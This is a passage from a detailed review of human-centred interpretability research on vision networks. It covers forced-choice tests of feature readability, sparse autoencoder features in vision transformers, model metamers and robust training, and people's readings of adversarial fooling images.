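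Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the forced-choice test on 767 units from nine models. The models ranged in size from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images paired with text. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

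With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret, and none was easier than Inception-V1. People again did better with photographs than with feature visualisations in every network where they saw both. Robust training made the visualisations more useful, as its supporters had predicted, but photographs still helped more. The researchers left vision transformers out of that comparison because the usual method did not produce coherent images for them.

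The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, which used new photographs from the very ends of a unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers also used photographs at the 99th percentile of activation. These still excited the unit strongly, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs would excite it more. Accuracy nevertheless dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were feature visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extremes guarantee nothing about its other responses, and in this experiment people's understanding began to fail very close to those extremes.

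### Right answers by elimination

If the nine images that excite the unit least all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, a viewer can correctly pick the other photograph without knowing what excites the unit. After the first experiment in 2020, a few of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they had answered this way.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much elimination helps. They kept the least exciting images but replaced the most exciting ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what excites the unit, so people should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above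 chance, and they differ from each other.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

Subtraction is only one way to correct for elimination, though. Suppose that people who understand a unit always answer correctly, and everyone else does as well as people did in the control. The share of answers that come from understanding is then

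(0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 57.5% for ResNet-50

(0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 56.9% for ViT-B/32

The two models are equal by this calculation. The control is good evidence against trusting the raw ranking, but much weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to read.

Borowski and colleagues found that photographs had an advantage over feature visualisations even when people saw no least exciting images and so could not use them to eliminate answers. The comparison of nine models is less reliable, because their scores were close together and elimination raised one model's score by 6.4 points more than another's. Nobody has measured the effect of elimination for the other seven.

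Researchers still use two-option tests. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, a 2026 paper on networks that learn without labels, participants decide which of two clusters of photographs matches a third. The experiment includes an untrained network with the same architecture, which gives a measured baseline instead of an assumed 50%.

### From units to sparse features

All of these tests also assume that individual units are the right thing to test. Olah and colleagues had already found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. People may do badly on such a unit because it has no single meaning, even if the network represents cats clearly in a combination of units.

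Suppose a layer has two units but represents three things. Cats move its two numbers in the direction (0.6, 0.8), cars in the direction (0.8, −0.6) and trees in the direction (−1, 0). A photograph of a cat might give (3, 4) and a photograph of a car (4, −3). The first unit rises for both, so the photographs that activate it most would include both cats and cars, while those that score highest along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would show only cats.

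With three directions and only two numbers, the same activations can be described in many ways. The pair (3, 4) is 5 parts cat, but it is also 8 parts cat, 4 parts car and 5 parts tree. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of such directions and describes each activation with only a few of them. Here the description would be 5 parts cat. The dictionaries in HOGgles similarly rebuilt a vector from a few atoms. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes their more recent spread to vision models.

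Colin and colleagues trained one for each of six vision transformers. For the base-size models, each image patch has a vector h of 768 numbers. The autoencoder computes

z = TopK(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

W and b give each of 7,680 features a score, and TopK keeps the 38 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ.

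The reconstruction accounted for 71% to 90% of the variance in the activations, depending on the model. The features depend partly on chance. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, 50% to 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match in the new set. Restricting the analysis to those features changed each model's main score by at most 3.3 points.

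### Pointing and describing

The new tasks have no wrong option to eliminate. For a given feature, participants saw an image synthesised with MACO, nine photographs that strongly excited the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the response changes.

In the first task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature was. Colin and colleagues call success at this localizability. They compared each click with a RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

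s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a spot of average heat always scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. If a feature occupies a small area and 80% of the pixels are below average heat, m is 0.8, and a click with p = 0.95 scores 0.875. For a spread-out feature with m = 0.5, a click with the same p scores 0.95.

Random clicking doesn't average 0.5 for every feature, although Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance. If every pixel is equally likely to be clicked, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the small one. The scoring therefore puts small features at somewhat of a disadvantage, which matters for one of the findings below.

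In the second task, participants described the feature in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers call success at this task semanticity and measured it in two ways. Plausibility is how well the description matches the nine photographs, as scored by CLIP. They cropped each photograph around its hottest point so that more precise descriptions would score higher. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same on whole images, but the longer description scored higher on the crops. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as scored by a language model.

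The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three features that contributed most to a classifier's answer for that photograph. Across the six models, this gave about 5,900 features, compared with 767 units in 2023. Most features got only a few responses each. In a pilot study, testing more features had given a more stable score for a model than testing fewer features more thoroughly.

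### The six models compared

About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. Two of the models, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, large general-purpose encoders trained without category labels. The table gives each model's median scores, with localizability out of 100. The third column shows the scores when the researchers compared the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

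| Model | Localizability | Localizability, HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

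People interpreted ViT-B's features better than those of any of the four foundation models, on both tasks. All four are about the same size as ViT-B, so size doesn't explain the difference.

The size of the difference depends on the heatmap method. ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points with RISE but only 1.4 with HSIC. ViT-S is just ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP with RISE and behind both with HSIC. Heatmaps only estimate where a feature responds, so a "correct" answer is one that matches that estimate. DINOv2 and SigLIP score low with both methods, so that result is safer.

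The plausibility scores have a similar problem, since CLIP was used for scoring and was also one of the models tested. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-and-text models. Among the base-size models, ViT-B still ranked first and SigLIP last, even when SigLIP was used for scoring.

ImageNet may also have given the supervised models an advantage. It supplied the photographs, the data for training the autoencoders, and the categories used to decide which features mattered. A model trained to sort labelled photographs into categories like these may have more features that match them. It is an open question whether the gap would remain with street scenes or X-rays.

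Of the six encoders, people were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, but it would clearly be a mistake to choose an encoder for its readable features based on how readable they seem. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers had treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

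### Capable models and focal features

None of the three measures correlated significantly with how well the models classified ImageNet photographs, divided scenes into regions, or grouped the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability and task performance are largely unrelated.

Six models are too few to support that. With six points, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy ran from −0.48 to −0.60, and those with scene segmentation from −0.54 to −0.77, so the more capable models in this set tended to be harder to read. For grouping, the correlations were close to zero. The data can't distinguish between no relationship and a fairly strong trade-off. But both this study and Zimmermann and colleagues' larger one rule out the hope that people would find features easier to read simply because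 models got better.

Readability did go with how focal a model's features are, meaning how far each one's response concentrates in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this from the heatmaps with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap x with n pixels, it is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives about 0.59, and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1. The average index for a model had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a response confined to a wheel gives the viewer something to name, while a response spread over half a street doesn't. The scoring of clicks can't have produced the result, since it works slightly against focal features.

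But people saw the same heatmaps as part of the explanation, and the heatmaps also determined where the photographs were cropped for plausibility. A sharper heatmap is a better hint, so the sharper hint may have helped viewers as much as the clearer feature did. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for the same relationship among individual units and found nothing reliable. Both results can be true, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared units, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models. The more focal of two features in the same model may therefore not be the easier one to read.

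Other properties of the six models may lie behind the correlation. Readability also correlated with how well a model's representation matched people's judgements of which objects are broadly alike. It tended to be lower where the autoencoder worked better, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between reconstruction quality and localizability across the six models. Reconstruction lost nearly 30% of the variance in the two supervised models, perhaps the part people would have found hardest to read. Colin and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-S and ViT-B have almost identical reconstruction quality but differ by 5.7 points.

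Training may affect localizability. Part of DINOv3's training objective explicitly encourages local features, and the model's localizability was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. The two models differ in other ways too, so a proper test would train the same model with and without that part of the objective.

### What the pictures contributed

Colin and colleagues always showed the synthesised image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so their scores don't measure how much the synthesised image helps by itself. The earlier experiments compared synthesised images with photographs, and the photographs were as good or better each time. In the occlusion test, adding synthesised images to the photographs made no difference. Those experiments used the 2017 method. MACO might do better, but we can't tell from scores for a combined display.

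No one did the clicking task without an explanation either. Colin and colleagues argue that participants had to understand the feature because there was no wrong option to eliminate. But the occlusion test also gave people no least exciting images to help them eliminate an option, and people with no references at all were still right 60% of the time. The features in the clicking task mattered for naming the object, so many of them were probably on the object. The instructions warned participants that a feature might be elsewhere, but some of the 71 to 86 points may still have come from people clicking on the most obvious thing in the photograph.

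*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability of predicting the model correctly with it minus the probability without it. By this measure, the usefulness of feature visualisations in the occlusion test was 7 percentage points (67% − 60%). The figure for localizability is unknown.

The survey defines a separate measure for debugging, which is the probability that someone fixes an error with the explanation minus the probability without it. None of these experiments measured that or asked people to predict an error. A person might correctly describe a feature as "bird feeder" and still not know that the network will label an empty feeder as a hummingbird, because the label depends on how much weight the classifier gives the feature and what else is in the photograph. To test whether the pictures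 help people predict errors, researchers could show people a new photograph with the pictures for its most active features, ask whether the classifier will get it wrong, and compare their answers with those of people who saw only the photograph.

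## Model metamers: different images that a network represents alike

Readability experiments measure how well people understand a network's features. Researchers can also use people's answers to test the network itself. They make an image that the network represents in almost the same way as a photograph of a cat, then ask people what the new image shows. For many networks, people see only noise in it.

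### From colour vision to networks

Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a given system, such as the eye. For example, yellow light of a single wavelength can look exactly like a mixture of red and green light, although the two have no wavelength in common. This happens because the eye has three types of colour sensor, and each gives a single response, whatever mixture of wavelengths caused it.

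Suppose a red lamp produces the responses (5, 1, 0) in the eye's three types of sensor, a green lamp produces (3, 5, 0), and a yellow lamp produces (8, 6, 0). The red and green lamps together also produce (8, 6, 0). The brain receives the same three numbers either way, so a person can't tell the mixture from the yellow. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) explain in *MAME* that matches like this helped show that people do not sense each wavelength of light separately.

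A model metamer is the equivalent for one layer of a network, matched to a given photograph.

Metamers expose invariances, the changes to an image that leave a system's response the same. People still recognise a cat when the light changes or the cat turns its head, and many researchers hoped that networks trained to recognise objects would learn similar invariances. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. If people share all of a network's invariances, they should see a cat in every image that the network can't distinguish from a photograph of a cat. If some of those images don't look like cats to them, the network ignores differences that matter to people.

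Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object rather than judge whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph. A network that learned only to name objects may discard the exact position of a cushion behind a cat, so the cushion could be in a different place in the metamer. A person would notice that the cushion had moved but would still see a cat.

The test can rule out a network as a description of human recognition, but it can't confirm one. A network that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

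Model metamers can also show where in a network the mismatch with human recognition begins. In the networks studied, two images that produce the same activations at one layer also produce the same activations at every later layer, so the set of metamers can grow with depth but never shrink. By making metamers for each layer in turn, researchers can find the layer at which people stop recognising them.

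### How Feather and colleagues made and tested them

Feather had introduced the method with other colleagues in 2019. The search starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of activations that the photograph produces at the chosen layer, and A′ is the list for the current image. It takes 24,000 steps and halves the maximum step size after every 3,000, so the last steps are at most 1/128 as large as the first.

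This is inversion without a prior. Feather and colleagues left it out on purpose because a prior would make the images look more natural and could hide the mismatch they were looking for.

Each metamer had to pass two checks. First, its activations had to match the photograph's much more closely, on three different measures, than the activations of two random photographs match each other. The researchers used a million random pairs for this comparison. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the photograph. For networks trained without labels, the researchers added a classifier so they could run this second check.

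The experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw an image and then a noise pattern, each for 0.3 seconds, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering its original. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had named 88.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. Across 12 experiments with images, 270 people passed the quality checks.

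### What people saw and heard

The first experiment had 22 participants and five networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. At the time, two of the five networks ranked highest on a benchmark that measures how well a network predicts activity in the brain's visual areas.

Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original photographs. People recognised fewer of the metamers from deeper layers, and did little better than guessing on those from the last layers. The networks still labelled the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Most metamers from the late layers looked like noise, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers. A second experiment, with 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets, showed the same decline in recognition.

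A poor match does not explain this, because the activations of metamer and photograph typically had a correlation close to 1, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

The mismatch also appears in networks that recognise speech. Listeners heard a two-second clip and picked the word in the middle from 793 options. In the laboratory, people had identified 86.3% of words in natural recordings. When 20 listeners heard metamers from two speech networks, their accuracy fell sharply for those from the late layers, which sounded like noise. Other researchers have since applied the method to networks that process graphs, in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

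### Changes that helped little

Feather and colleagues tested whether training with labels makes metamers unrecognisable, since people don't learn to see from a million labelled photographs. They compared four self-supervised networks, including SimCLR, with networks of the same design trained with labels. Some of the self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but for the last layers people again came close to guessing. Self-supervised networks are trained directly for invariance to changes such as cropping, but they evidently acquire many other invariances too.

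Another known difference is that networks tend to rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. Training on stylised images, which replace the textures in photographs but keep the shapes, reduces this tendency. But this training made no measurable difference to the metamers of ResNet-50 or AlexNet.

The researchers also tried adding the prior that Mahendran and Vedaldi had used for inversion, a preference for smooth images. People then recognised more of AlexNet's metamers, but still far fewer than ordinary photographs. The prior also made the activations harder to match. With the heaviest smoothing, only two of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first layer passed the checks.

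### Robust training

Robust training made the largest difference. Researchers invented it to protect networks against adversarial images. At each training step, a program searches for the small change δ to a photograph x that does the most harm, and then adjusts the network's weights w so that it gives the right label y anyway:

minimise over w the average of max L(x + δ, y; w), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. A common limit is 3, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, alters each value by about 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

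Suppose a network could distinguish cats from dogs by the shape of their ears or by a faint, fine pattern in their fur. A change of this size could reverse the pattern but could hardly alter the ears. A network that relied on the pattern would keep misclassifying the altered photographs, so training would push it to use the ears instead. This is a plausible explanation of why robust training works, though the reasons are still debated.

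Feather and colleagues tested five robust vision networks, and people recognised the metamers of all five significantly better than those of ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size had no such effect, so the benefit depends on choosing the most harmful change. The robust networks' late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. People's scores may also overstate how recognisable these metamers are, because people choosing from only 16 options can still identify a badly distorted image.

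Robust training also helped in a stricter test, in which viewers had to tell a synthesised image from its original. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) describes measuring how far from the centre of gaze the two images must be before viewers can no longer distinguish them. According to Kamao and colleagues, metamers from robust networks account better for peripheral vision.

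Robust training targets adversarial images, which look the same as the originals to people but get a different label from the network. It was not guaranteed to help with metamers, which produce the same activations as the originals but may look different to people.

A network's robustness is a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers are. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but mainly because the robustly trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 robustly trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

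Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. One began with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain. The other blurred its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, a step that many networks skip. Suppose a layer keeps every second value of the striped row 0, 10, 0, 10. It outputs 0, 0, as it would for the black row 0, 0, 0, 0, so the stripes and the black row become metamers. If the layer first averages neighbouring pairs, the stripes give 5, 5 and the black row still gives 0, 0.

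People recognised the metamers of the blurring version much better, mainly those from intermediate layers. A change in design can thus remove a specific invariance that people don't share. The blurring did little to make metamers from the final layers more recognisable, so other mismatches must have remained there.

### Networks looking at each other's metamers

The researchers showed each vision network's metamers to all the others. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but they did better with metamers from robust networks. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised too.

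Much of the mismatch therefore consists of invariances specific to one network. ResNet-50 is invariant to some differences that people notice, but other networks trained on similar photographs respond to them. These images don't show that machines share a way of seeing that people lack. Robust training seems to remove some of these invariances, since it makes the metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize.

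People might also have peculiar invariances. For example, there could be an image that one person's visual system can't distinguish from a cat but that looks like noise to everyone else. Nobody can synthesise such an image, because the search requires access to all the responses in the person's brain and to how they would change as the image changed. Feather and colleagues argue that peculiar invariances are not inevitable, since changes in training and design reduce them in networks. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people have none.

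Metamers also provide information about networks that existing tests do not. How well people recognised a network's metamers was not significantly related to the network's score for predicting brain activity or to its accuracy on unusual images, such as line drawings.

### Does it matter if the metamers are odd?

The images that match a photograph of a cat at a late layer include the photograph itself, probably many other pictures of cats, and a vast number of noisy patterns. A search that starts from noise may nearly always end at one of these patterns. If no camera records anything like them, studying them may reveal little about how the network recognises photographs.

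Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample the matching images evenly. They argue that uneven sampling could exaggerate the mismatch for one network relative to another, but could not produce the mismatch itself. This is right for the hypothesis they tested, which covers every image that the network can't distinguish from the cat. A single such image that people can't recognise is enough to refute it.

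The objection is stronger when the aim is to explain errors. A noisy metamer that a network labels "cat" is a kind of false alarm, but the sea water that a detector reported as a car was in a real photograph. Feather and colleagues themselves note that networks often agree well with people on natural images and sounds, and diverge from them on signals unlike those in the networks' training data.

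More recent methods search the set of matching images in other ways, which helps show how much the result depends on starting from noise and matching a single network.

### Matching several networks at once

If much of the mismatch is specific to individual networks, an image that matches several of them should be easier for people to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program adjusts an image to match each network's activations in turn, switching networks every ten steps and cycling through the set for 40,000 steps. One set combined four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. Others consisted of robust convolutional networks, vision transformers or robust vision transformers.

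Lukas and colleagues evaluated the images using about 25 other networks and nine automatic measures of image quality. No human viewers took part, so the claim that people can recognise the images is the researchers' own impression.

Metamers from the two convolutional sets stayed recognisable to other networks even when they came from a layer 80% of the way through. Other networks recognised 41.9% of these late metamers on average, whereas the rate in earlier experiments had usually been below 20%. Metamers from robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. Those from ordinary transformers were neither natural-looking nor easy to recognise.

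The improvement supports the view that one network's peculiarities cause much of the trouble, but it does not show that any of the networks shares people's invariances. Suppose the original image from the two-pixel camera is (5, 3). An encoder that subtracts the second pixel from the first can't distinguish it from (9, 7), and an encoder that adds the two pixels can't distinguish it from (8, 0). Only (5, 3) matches the original in both encoders. Adding networks to the set can therefore bring back the original photograph even if each one has invariances that people lack.

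Networks are also imperfect substitutes for human viewers. The judging networks had an average recognition rate of 47.7% for early-layer metamers and 54.7% for middle-layer ones, although the early metamers should be the closest copies of the photographs. Leftover noise that people would ignore may have caused errors. Lukas and colleagues note that small changes can make networks misclassify images that remain clear to people.

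### Searching as far from the original as possible

A metamer search stops once it has a good match, however near or far from the original that is. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that looks for the most different image a unit will tolerate. For a reference image x₀, it tries to do two things at once:

make ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ as large as possible

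make |u(x) − u(x₀)| as small as possible

Here u is the activation of one unit, usually the network's score for a category such as "cup", and h is the representation at some earlier stage, which can be the pixels themselves. Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness from 0 to 10, u is the first pixel minus the second, and the reference is (5, 3). The method would produce (10, 8), which has the same difference and is as far from the reference as the brightness range allows.

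The method doesn't need gradients, so in principle researchers could use it on a living brain. It starts with 50 candidate images, keeps those that do best on the two goals, makes new candidates similar to them, and repeats this up to 500 times. An image generator trained on natural images produces all the candidates, so the search has a strong prior toward natural-looking images.

Tausani and colleagues ran it on 77 category scores of a robust ResNet-50. When they stretched the pixels, the resulting images were further from their references than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. The references were feature visualisations, which had very high scores to begin with, so although the scores fell by 34% on average, most of the new images still scored higher than 99.9% of natural photographs. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle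 layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or produced several copies of the object.

In this study, 25 people saw 540 images for a twentieth of a second each and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images made for the robust network significantly better than those made for an ordinary ResNet-50, which agrees with the metamer experiments. But the advantage of robust training shrank with depth. Recognition got worse as the researchers stretched deeper layers of the robust network, while the ordinary network's deep-layer images were its easiest to recognise.

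People also named the images that most strongly activated the robust network's units about as accurately as they named real photographs. Someone who looked only at these feature visualisations would have concluded that the network represents cups almost as people do, and would have missed the stranger images that also activate the cup unit.

Noisy starting images cannot be the whole explanation for the mismatch. The generator kept the search close to natural-looking images, and people still had more trouble with the images from the ordinary network.

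The comparison with metamers is loose, however. The generator probably makes the images easier to read, as priors do elsewhere. Images for the ordinary network lacked the fine patterns that usually appear in its feature visualisations, which Tausani and colleagues attribute to the generator. Stretch-and-Squeeze also preserves only one score, whereas a metamer preserves the activations of a whole layer. An image can keep its "cup" score while gaining a higher score for "bucket", so a viewer who fails to see a cup may agree with the network's classification.

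Tausani and colleagues gave the same images to six network designs, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The robust versions' accuracy rose and fell with people's across the different kinds of image, but only some of the ordinary versions' did. The results of a study that uses networks as judges may therefore depend on which networks it uses. The decline with depth may also depend on the type of robust training. When the training limited how much any single pixel value could change, images from deeper layers were at least as easy to recognise as the others, but only networks judged them.

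### Starting from what people can't distinguish

All these methods start with images that a network treats alike and then check them with an observer. MAME, a method from Kamao and colleagues, instead starts with a photograph, changes it gradually, and uses people's answers to find where they begin to see a difference.

A robust ResNet-50 supplies only the directions of change. At an early, a middle and a late layer, the researchers measured how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over the whole image:

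Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k. The sum discards position, so G describes the texture of an image more than its layout. From 1,000 photographs, they extracted the main ways in which G varies and used three of these per layer as directions.

Eight people took part. In each trial they saw the photograph and an altered version in random order, then one of the two again, and decided which it was. The images appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of gaze. The program made the next change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after an error. The size of the change therefore settles where two correct answers in a row have a 50% chance, which means each answer is correct about 71% of the time (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

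People were much less sensitive to changes at the early layer. At 4 degrees, the just-noticeable change was 50.7 at the early layer, 0.51 at the middle layer and 0.17 at the late one, on a scale where 1 is the typical variation among photographs. The scales of different layers are hard to compare, but the just-noticeable changes were also largest for the early layer on four measures of image similarity.

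Even a tiny step in one of these directions changes the early layer's activations, so the layer responds to differences that people miss. This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that networks agree best with people at early layers, because the two studies ran different tests. Feather and colleagues asked whether images that a network represents alike also look like the same kind of thing to people, and at early layers they do. Kamao and colleagues asked whether the network represents images alike when people can't tell them apart, and at the early layer it does not.

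Some of the insensitivity may come from the eye. People see fine detail poorly away from the centre of gaze, and the early-layer threshold rose from 50.7 at 4 degrees to 70.8 at 12, while the late-layer threshold hardly changed. The task also measured whether people could see any difference, and a viewer who notices one may still call both images a cat. Kamao and colleagues say that their method would work with other tasks, including naming, which could show how far an image can move in each direction before people stop seeing a cat. Feather and colleagues could test that boundary only from the network's side.

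## Adversarial images shown to people

Years before the metamer experiments, another set of images had convinced many researchers that networks and people recognise objects in different ways. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made "fooling images", which looked like static or abstract designs to people but which AlexNet assigned to familiar categories with near certainty.

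The patterns came from a program that imitates evolution. It keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, changes one of them at random, and puts the new image in any category where it scores higher than the current one. In one version, the program changes pixels individually, and the results look like television static. In the other, it changes a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces stripes, grids and repeated shapes.

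After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the regular patterns was 88%, similar to its confidence in photographs. Static was harder to evolve. Median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations, but for 45 categories the program still found static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. Many of the patterns repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. A network sensitive to the overall structure of a remote control should be less confident when an image has too many rows of buttons. Retraining networks that read handwritten digits didn't solve the problem, because the program kept finding new images that fooled them. By 2018 Brendel and others were describing adversarial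 images as an "astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines".

But Nguyen and colleagues had also noticed that the patterns were related to their labels. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. They thought people would not name these objects unprompted, but could often begin to see the reason for a label once they knew it.

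### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019) noted in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that few researchers had checked how people interpret such images. They recruited 1,800 people online and told most of them about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. The participants guessed the machine's answer for each image.

In the first experiment, people saw 48 of the regular fooling images, each with the machine's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For 45 of the 48 images, people preferred the machine's label.

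Anyone might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a picture of a round golden blob, so in the second experiment people chose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Even then, 91% of participants picked the network's first choice more often than not. In the third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them matched the network more often than chance would predict. The figure was 90% in a version that didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?".

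People could match even images of static to labels to some extent. They saw eight of these images at once, plus a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that matched. They chose each of the eight correctly more often than chance. Three further experiments used handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures, such as an orange that a network labels a power drill. In these experiments, between 83% and 89% of participants did better than chance.

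Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images, including misleading ones, but they did not claim that people recognised the objects. People distinguish between looking like something and being it, so a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't express this distinction because it has to pick the best label from its list. On this view, people and classifiers both detect that a fooling image somewhat resembles a bagel, but only people can also say that it isn't one.

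They also doubted that people could decipher faint changes to every pixel, such as those that make a network label a well-known photograph of a panda as a gibbon. They argued that the limits of the eye might explain that failure, in which case it would reflect a difference in performance rather than in competence.

### How much agreement was there?

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine. They objected mainly to how Zhou and Firestone had counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. By this count, 45% of people guessing blindly would agree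 with it, and a person who matched it on only 2 of the 48 images would count the same as one who matched it on all 48.

The average share of images on which people matched the machine gives a better idea of the size of the effect:

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Regular patterns, first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
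| Regular patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Same, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, none agreed with the machine on as many as half the images. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and much of the agreement on the others came from a few pictures that resembled their category, such as a "chainlink fence" image that looks like a chainlink fence. On average, the machine's label was people's ninth or tenth most popular choice. Random guessing would put it near the middle of the list, much lower than that, so the labels clearly meant something to people.

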